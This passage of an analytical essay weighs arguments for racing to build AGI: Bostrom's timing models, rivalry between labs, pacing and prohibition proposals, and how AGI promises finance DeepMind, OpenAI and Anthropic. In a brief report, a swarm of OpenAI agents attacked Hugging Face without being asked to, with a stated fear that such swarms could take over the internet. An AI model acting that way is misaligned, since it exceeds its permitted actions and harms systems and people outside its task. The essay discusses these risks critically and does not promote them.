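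Aguirre's approach would allow AlphaFold, GenCast and assistants that answer questions in any field. It would probably rule out having ten thousand sufficiently capable agents work unsupervised for 88 hours on a problem like Navier–Stokes. It would certainly rule out Amodei's "country of geniuses", on which his forecast for biology depends. Researchers could still use AI throughout their work, but a person would have to be involved at every step.

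In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be general and intelligent but have no goals of its own. It would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would also report its uncertainty.

To do that, it would average over all the theories that fit the data instead of relying on the best one. Suppose one theory, with a 90 per cent chance of being right, puts the risk that a new drug harms a patient at 0.1 per cent. A rival theory, with a 10 per cent chance of being right, puts it at 30 per cent. A system that used only the better theory would report a risk of 0.1 per cent, while one that averaged over both would report about 3 per cent. If regulators refuse any drug with a risk above 1 per cent, the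 two methods lead to opposite decisions.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to speed up science and as a guardrail for other AIs. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm another AI's proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high. They accept that a person could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answers. An honest answer can also change what it describes, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained this way can match the agents that companies already sell.

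A Scientist AI would suit the problems on Hassabis's list that begin with a question, such as what causes a disease or how gravity fits with quantum theory. It would be less useful to a company that wants its software written overnight. It could also make slower progress in science, because researchers often learn by trying something and seeing what happens, and a system that never acts would need people or another AI to run its experiments.

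## The cost of waiting and the fear that others will build it

Each of these alternatives would probably bring new medicines and discoveries more slowly than a successful AGI would. Companies that want to build AGI argue against waiting because people are dying of diseases that AGI might cure, and because somebody less careful may build it first. These two reasons make up the fifth premise.

The first reason is personal for Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he himself survived a cancer they couldn't have treated fifty years ago. About 170,000 people die every day worldwide, or 62 million a year. If AGI could prevent even half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 31 million preventable deaths.

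### Bostrom's two calculations

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made the delay argument by estimating how many potential lives would be lost if people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, but did so later than they could have. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. With ten billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. If they each lived for about a century, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

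Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of extinction loses as many possible lives, on average, as a delay of ten million years. He therefore argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

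The answer changes for someone who counts only the people alive now, because those people gain nothing from a galaxy their descendants settle after they die. Someone who takes this "person-affecting" view has to weigh the risk that people alive now die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view favours more speed, and in 2026 he calculated how much more.

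Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replied that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He compared launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, superintelligence stops ageing and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Compared with never building superintelligence, launching it raises life expectancy if

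(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33.3 per cent.

In reality people could also launch later, after making the system safer. The table shows how long it would be best to wait, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for several levels of risk and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10 per cent means that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

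| Risk if launched today | Progress of 1% a year | Progress of 10% a year | Progress of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If a launch has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone and progress reduces that risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting a year would lower it to 18 per cent, which saves 2 per cent of the population on average. But in Bostrom's model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. Each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2 per cent. After eight months, waiting longer would clearly lose more lives than it saves. The launch then goes ahead with a risk of about 18.6 per cent, or about 1.5 billion deaths on average.

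Bostrom also argues for building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system itself. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to the calculation

The eight-month wait depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which is about 200 million people, but only 62 million actually die, or 0.75 per cent. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are young. With realistic death rates, which rise slowly as today's population ages, the best wait in the same example is about ten years and the risk at launch is about 7 per cent, so the model supports waiting much longer than its published results suggest.

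The benefits are also uncertain. Nobody knows whether any amount of intelligence can stop ageing, and in the model everyone's death rate falls on the day AGI is launched, without years of clinical trials first. Bostrom points out that better medicine from another source would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait for AGI would do them less harm than a ten-year wait does now. The case for hurrying therefore gets weaker the more that specialised systems like AlphaFold can do for medicine.

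A heart patient can refuse risky surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people. Their interests differ, so no launch date suits them all. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, a woman of 90 with four years left should accept a risk of up to 83 per cent, while a child with 75 years left should accept no more than 21 per cent.

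An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives who hope to benefit personally. Not all older people want to take this gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 if the race continues, and calls the case for speeding it up "abhorrent".

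The most important omission is everyone who hasn't been born yet. The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* favours safety even if a future person counts for only a millionth as much as a living one. It includes people in settled galaxies, which some readers may find too speculative, but more people will probably be born in the next hundred years than are alive today. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a ten-year delay would prevent none.

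Bostrom deliberately set these people aside. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it overall. That caveat is easily lost, as in Jack Clark's (2026) heading for his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*: "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

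### The argument from rivalry

Even if the world should build AGI soon, it doesn't follow that any particular company should do it. The usual reason for a company to build it is that somebody else will otherwise. In May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Their announcement argued that the world needed a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

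In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, though it has not yet stopped competing with anyone. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

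Anthropic makes the same argument about OpenAI and everyone else. Lawfare reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take the dangers seriously enough. In an explanation quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic describes AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls building it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic wants developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

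Some invented figures show when such a bet reduces the risk. Suppose the likely winner of the race has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10 per cent chance. If the newcomer has one chance in three of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20 to 16.7 per cent. But another competitor also leaves everyone less time for safety work. If the extra haste adds more than 3.3 percentage points to each company's risk, the newcomer's entry raises the overall risk despite its greater care.

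AI company founders aren't well placed to judge these figures, because nearly all of them can believe they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right. DeepMind set out to be first, Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google wouldn't get there first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do better. In March 2023 Musk, who had by then left OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and registered his own AI company, xAI.

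Competition has made companies hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and within five months Google had merged its two main AI laboratories. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public then, partly to avoid speeding up the race. The race started anyway, which supports the view that one company's restraint achieves little. Anthropic later joined the race, and in *Two Anthropics* Dubach now calls it the "most aggressive frontier scaler" and the company most likely to build the dangerous thing it warns about.

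In Anthropic's defence, a careful competitor can also influence the others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Nobody has measured whether this influence has reduced the danger more than Anthropic's competition has increased it.

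The rivalry argument also depends on facts about the rival that can change. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

A company can't rely fully on both halves of the fifth premise. If others would build AGI nearly as fast, the company's withdrawal wouldn't delay any cures by much. If its withdrawal would cause a long delay, the company is setting the pace and can't claim that the race would go on regardless.

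### Asking for restraint from inside the race

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei warned of dangers including AI that escapes human control, terrorists with biological weapons and dictators with perfect surveillance, but he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on.

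He did think democracies could slow down slightly. They could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines for making them, which would delay those countries by a few years, and use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. Quartz took his position to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, and remarked that he was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital".

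In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding rules. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. In the same essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. That accusation may be unfair, because legal limits would also bind competitors, which is the kind of restraint the rivalry argument recommends. But a company gives up little by asking for limits that may never come, so its sincerity is easier to judge from what it does without them.

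By September, Amodei had decided that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

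He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom recommends a pause late in development for the same reason.

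Bostrom's way of counting supports Amodei here. Two years of deaths at the present rate come to about 124 million people, or 1.5 per cent of the population. Even someone who cares only about people alive now should accept a two-year delay if it lowers the chance of AGI killing everyone by about 1.5 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if AGI wouldn't immediately prevent every death.

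Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

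Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other steps depend on its competitors and on governments, partly because some kinds of cooperation between competitors could be illegal without government support. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had backed the call. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that policymakers' reactions varied more.

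Six weeks later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus warns investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the full text that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but won't pace itself any further unless the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

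A promise to slow down if others do is sensible between competitors who would each prefer a slower race but fear losing it, and the evaluators could check that everyone keeps the bargain. But "the whole industry" is a vague condition, and a single company anywhere that refused to join could give all the others a reason to continue.

A precise agreement would state in advance what makes companies stop and start again. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed one. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and other developers would pause related work. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. A trigger like this would let outsiders tell whether a company had kept its promise.

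### Calls for a prohibition

Others want governments to forbid superintelligence without waiting for the companies to agree. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to prohibit superintelligence.

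The statement's second condition addresses the objection about consent. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it isn't a neutral pollster, but the companies have no comparable evidence that the public accepts the risk.

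The delay argument counts heavily against a permanent prohibition, and scientists might take decades to reach a consensus, or never reach one. It counts less against a prohibition that covers only superintelligence, because researchers could still use AI to look for medicines. How much patients would lose depends on how much of the expected progress requires a system that surpasses people at nearly everything.

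An American law halting development would address the domestic half of the rivalry argument, since it would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike, but it wouldn't bind China. Amodei argued in January that the world lacks any meaningful way to enforce a halt there. But in a footnote to the same essay, he wrote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". They work because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, which would also help inspectors verify a treaty. Inspectors would also need access to data centres in both countries, which neither government has offered.

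## How the promise pays for long research programmes

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all raised large sums by describing what a finished system would do, before they had much to sell. Nobody could have raced towards AGI without that money. A promise to solve everything attracts money very effectively, for reasons that have little to do with whether the promise will come true.

### Why the promise attracts money

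The case for funding a long research programme depends mostly on how much success would be worth. Suppose a system that could solve most of the world's problems would be worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and an attempt to build it costs $500 billion. The attempt's expected value exceeds its cost if the chance of success is above 0.5 per cent. Hardly anyone can be sure the chance is lower than that, because no evidence would distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance. So even someone who expects the attempt to fail may agree that somebody should pay for it.

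The calculation is less favourable for an investor, who receives only part of the benefit. If the company kept 1 per cent of the value it created, success would be worth $1 trillion to its owners, and the chance of success would have to be above 50 per cent. The benefit to the world is therefore a better argument for public spending than for private investment, though companies have mostly used it to sell shares. The same arithmetic would support any project whose backers claimed a large enough benefit.

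A second advantage of promising AGI is that a failed product doesn't refute the promise. IBM made a much more specific promise, that its Watson system would help doctors choose cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a version of Watson and then shelved it. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of the business. By contrast, when a chatbot disappoints its users, its developer can fairly reply that it never claimed the chatbot was AGI.

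Funders are right not to overreact to one failure, but if they explain away each failure as it comes, they will never notice the combined evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI is near, and expects 60 per cent of ambitious products to disappoint if it is near and 80 per cent if it isn't. One disappointment should lower the funder's estimate only from 30 to 24 per cent, but ten in a row should lower it to about 2 per cent.

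A success along the way raises the estimate, in this example from 30 to 46 per cent. That is also reasonable, provided the success was more likely if AGI is near. But a company chooses which successes to present as steps towards AGI. DeepMind presented AlphaFold that way, although it was a specialised system.

Finally, the promise of AGI sets no date or budget at which the work ends. Hassabis used to describe DeepMind as an Apollo programme for AI, but Apollo had a definite end. In 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The programme cost about $25 billion, and in July 1969 anyone with a television could see that it had succeeded. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the remaining landings, because meeting Kennedy's goal had removed the main reason to fund more.

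Hassabis has said that he and his co-founders expected AGI to take about twenty years, which would mean around 2030. But this was a forecast for "step one", and missing it would not have ended the funding. "Step two", solving everything else, can never be finished, because people will always have more problems.

### How promises become obligations

Sociologists have a name for the study of such promises, the sociology of expectations. One of its founders, the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente, described in his 1993 doctoral thesis how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement:

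1. Researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something valuable, in order to win attention and money.
2. Funders accept the promise and put it on their agenda. They now have a stake in it and will have to justify the money they spent.
3. The people who made the promise have to deliver, so they divide it into targets and hire staff to meet them.
4. Rivals see the money and the targets, conclude that they can't afford to be left behind, and make promises of their own.

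Van Lente and Arie Rip used Moore's law as an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the period to two years. Chip makers came to treat the forecast as a schedule. Each assumed its competitors would keep to it and spent whatever it took to do the same. Their equipment suppliers planned around the same dates. The prediction held for decades partly because so many people felt obliged to meet it.

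*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 review of the field by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, defines technological expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". They are "real-time" because they have effects in the present, whether or not they come true. They attract investment, guide people's choice of work and give them a reason to cooperate. Britain, for example, funded the Alvey Programme in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project years before anyone knew whether the Japanese machines would be useful.

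Borup and his colleagues also noted that researchers are often less certain about their work than the people further away who rely on it, such as investors and officials. AI is unusual because several of the most confident forecasters run laboratories. But they also have to raise money, so they belong to both groups.

A promise that attracts funding this way can still come true. Moore's law did, while the Fifth Generation's social promises, funded through the same process, did not. The theory is useful for examining who has taken on an obligation, to whom, and what happens if they can't meet it, rather than for judging whether the promise will come true.

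### DeepMind

DeepMind raised its first couple of million dollars in 2010, most of it from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel's fund. Elon Musk invested $5 million after meeting Hassabis in 2012. According to the journalist Brian Merchant's 2024 report on the industry's business models for the AI Now Institute, Hassabis caught Musk's interest by describing the risks of AI. So the dangers of AI, as well as its benefits, helped to raise money, which makes sense, since both depend on the technology being extremely powerful.

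In December 2013 DeepMind published its results on Atari games. Google bought the company the next month, for $500 million according to Merchant and as much as $650 million according to others. DeepMind was less than four years old and had no product on sale, but it had a group of excellent researchers, one striking result and the two-step plan.

Google then paid for years of research with little in return. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 its parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, in 2020, but this is weak evidence of demand because its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, which decided what to pay.

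During those years DeepMind beat the world's best Go players and built AlphaFold. A start-up that had to find customers might have done neither. The best argument for financing research with a very broad promise is that it gave DeepMind's researchers time to work on problems that had no market. Google also had narrower reasons to pay, such as keeping DeepMind's staff away from competitors and using DeepMind's methods to cut the energy needed to cool its data centres.

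After ChatGPT was released, DeepMind had to defend Google's main business as well as pursue its promise to solve intelligence and then everything else. Google merged its laboratories in 2023 and made Hassabis responsible for Gemini, which has to compete every month for users and business customers.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that donors had pledged $1 billion. The charity eventually received about $130 million, far too little to train the models it planned. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A cap that high only makes sense if the founders thought returns could be even larger.

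That spring an interviewer, Connie Loizos, asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. In the answer Merchant quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said that they could laugh, but he believed it would happen.

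This extends the leverage argument to OpenAI's own lack of a business plan, treating it as another problem for AGI to solve. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. OpenAI's legal documents warned investors that it might be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would have after AGI.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it a licence only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This was meant to stop one company from owning something intended to benefit everybody. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration, so the two companies kept revising the terms.

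| Date | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What it would mean for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | No rights to the AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit, according to The Information | No rights to the AGI |
| October 2025 | An independent panel would check OpenAI's declaration | Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end, but it would keep rights to the models until 2032 |
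| April 2026 | It no longer matters | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology can do |

When large sums depended on the promise of AGI, the two companies first defined it in terms of profit and then took it out of the contract. Under the 2023 terms, a chatbot that made a fortune from advertising could have counted as AGI, but a machine that rediscovered general relativity at a loss could not. The lawyers used profit because they needed a test that a court could apply, and nobody could give them one for a system that solves everything.

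By September 2025 Altman was using the promise to justify much larger projects. In a short essay, *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or how to provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. With too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two. "No one wants to make that choice," he wrote, "so let's go build." He wanted OpenAI to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

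Data centres drawing 10 gigawatts constantly would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a tenth of what the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. When OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate project in January 2025, they estimated that this much capacity would cost about $500 billion. That would fund the US National Cancer Institute, which spends roughly $7 billion a year, for about 70 years.

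That comparison isn't quite fair, since the computers could do many other things. Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring has the same problem. Most of OpenAI's computing power serves customers or trains new models, so extra capacity might go to neither cancer research nor tutoring. He gave no estimate of the chance that 10 gigawatts would be enough, or of what else a cure would require. If clinical trials take as long as they do now, a lack of computing power isn't the main obstacle to most cures.

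In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so the plan shrank by less than it seems. But nobody at OpenAI suggested that the smaller plan would make it less able to cure diseases, which shows that the spending and the promise are only loosely connected.

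### Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Anthropic's presentation to investors in spring 2023 centred on commercial prospects rather than cures. The company predicted that models like the one it was planning could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch.

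When Anthropic went public, it wrote in its prospectus that AI could make it possible to cure major diseases, including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, and to "solve problems that have resisted generations of human effort" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). Amodei told investors in a video that humanity could enter an "age of miracles" (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, described an earlier draft of the prospectus as a bet that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

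In the prospectus, Anthropic also offers an early result as evidence, saying that Claude has discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for editing genes. A month before the filing, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the prediction and the discovery together. Even if the machine proves useful, it may take a while to reach patients. Scientists first used CRISPR to edit genes in 2012, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023.

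Amodei's deadline is also loose, because nobody can tell when the prediction has failed unless he names a starting date. He gave the same five to ten years in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, but there he counted them from the arrival of powerful AI.

Unlike the OpenAI of 2019, Anthropic has customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected the main figures from the filing and what Anthropic told investors.

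| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

At the start of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. Its reported net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but about nine-tenths came from notes that investors could convert into shares. These notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and under accounting rules the increase counts as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

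In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, written about the draft in September 2026, the technology writer John Gruber told readers that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was as crazy as the company. The final filing shows that he was wrong about the second quarter, at least before interest and changes in the value of the notes. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so investors had given it about fifteen times what it had needed so far.

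It will need the rest for computing power. Reporters who read the filing arrived at different totals for what it has agreed to buy:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion.
- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of it, or $441 billion.
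- Mowshowitz and Parekh both arrived at roughly $800 billion. Parekh's total includes about $161 billion to lease systems built around Google's chips and $115 billion for Google's cloud service.

The differences probably come from which leases and optional purchases each included. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and 48 cents of each dollar went to computing, the company would take about 25 years to spend $800 billion. Much of the money is due far sooner, so revenue has to keep growing quickly, but Anthropic expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot.

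The obligation van Lente describes is now a legal one. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers while its customers can leave whenever they like. Unlike a research charity, which can change direction if it loses faith in AGI, a company that owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers has to find a use for them, most obviously by training and selling a more capable model.

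Anthropic's plan also depends on recursive self-improvement, and the prospectus lists the dangers. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warnings that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and get worse, and that the company may not notice a sharp acceleration until after it has happened. Anthropic was therefore asking investors to fund a process it might fail to track.

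Investors bought about 956 million new Anthropic shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). They paid $79 billion, a tenth of Mowshowitz's total. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Gruber thought the offering made sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to build a godlike superintelligence. Analysts at the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that, to be worth $965 billion, its value in May, Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40 to 50 per cent of it after the direct costs of providing its service. That revenue would be five to seven times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Such growth would be among the fastest in business history, but Anthropic could achieve it without building a superintelligence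 or curing any disease, if businesses bought enough software, customer service and legal work from it.

### The Genesis Mission

Governments can make the same promise with public money. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and new AI models in a single platform, and to use AI agents and robotic laboratories to test hypotheses. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within a decade.

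The mission doesn't depend on AGI and, unlike the companies' plans, it has deadlines. The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and in February the department published a list of 26. The order also gave it 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate that the platform could work on at least one challenge. Outsiders can check whether a team has met deadlines like these, which they can't do with a promise to solve everything.

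The ten-year goal is much harder to check because the government hasn't said how it will measure output per researcher. If it counts papers, doubling output will be easy, since AI can write them. If it measures growth, output per researcher has been falling for decades, so doubling it would be a remarkable achievement.

The order contained no new money, which only Congress can provide. In December the department announced $320 million for the mission's first projects, as well as agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is a small sum compared with the companies' own spending. But the agreements are an example of van Lente's process. The government adopted a promise that the companies had spent years making, the companies gained an official partner that repeats it, and scientists at the national laboratories now have a reason to describe their projects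 as work for AI.

The mission also raises a risk for research budgets. A government that expects to double the productivity of science might be tempted to fund less of it, and if the doubling didn't happen, the country would lose the unfunded research as well as the expected gains. Earlier in 2025 the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half and the National Institutes of Health by about 40 per cent. It didn't justify the cuts by saying that AI would replace the research, and Congress refused most of them.

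### Marketing or belief

Merchant thinks the best way to understand the promise of AGI is to look at what it does for a company. It helps the company attract investment, sell software to businesses, recruit staff and gain influence. He sees this as part of a long tradition. In 1973 McCarthy said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he and his colleagues were trying to get money for a summer study. A month before OpenAI's launch, Musk advised his co-founders to make the announcement appeal to ordinary people, since there was "a lot of value" in having the public on their side.

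These facts show that the founders knew a good story would help them, but people with sincere plans need good stories too. McCarthy went on to work on AI for half a century, and Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said in 2019.

There is a strong case that several of the founders were sincere. Shane Legg was publishing forecasts of human-level AI before DeepMind existed, when the subject was more likely to harm a researcher's career than help it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Nobody was selling such a product yet, so the warning is unlikely to have been advertising.

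A sincere promise can still be unreliable. Suppose a hundred founders give their honest opinions of what AI will achieve, some too pessimistic and some too optimistic, and investors give the most money to those who describe the largest prize. The companies that grow will then tend to belong to the optimists, even though nobody has exaggerated on purpose. Promises selected this way need checking, as winning bids at auctions do, because both tend to come from people who overestimated the value.

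The other reply to Merchant is that revenue growth has made his argument out of date. When he wrote, OpenAI expected revenue of $3.4 billion a year, Anthropic hoped to reach an annual rate of $850 million, and he doubted that the industry had found a business model. Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its current operations, and they pay because Claude writes useful code, not because it may one day cure Alzheimer's disease. That refutes the claim that the companies have nothing to sell. But their commitments and share prices depend on much larger revenue that hasn't arrived, so they still need the promise of AGI to justify both.

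It would help to know how much of their spending goes to science. If the companies mainly want to solve the problems on their lists, they should use a substantial part of their computing power for medicine or energy even when selling it to businesses would earn more. The available figures are fragments:

- When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for making society more resilient to AI. That is less than 2 per cent of the $1.4 trillion that Altman mentioned for computing a few days later, and the foundation set no deadline for spending it.
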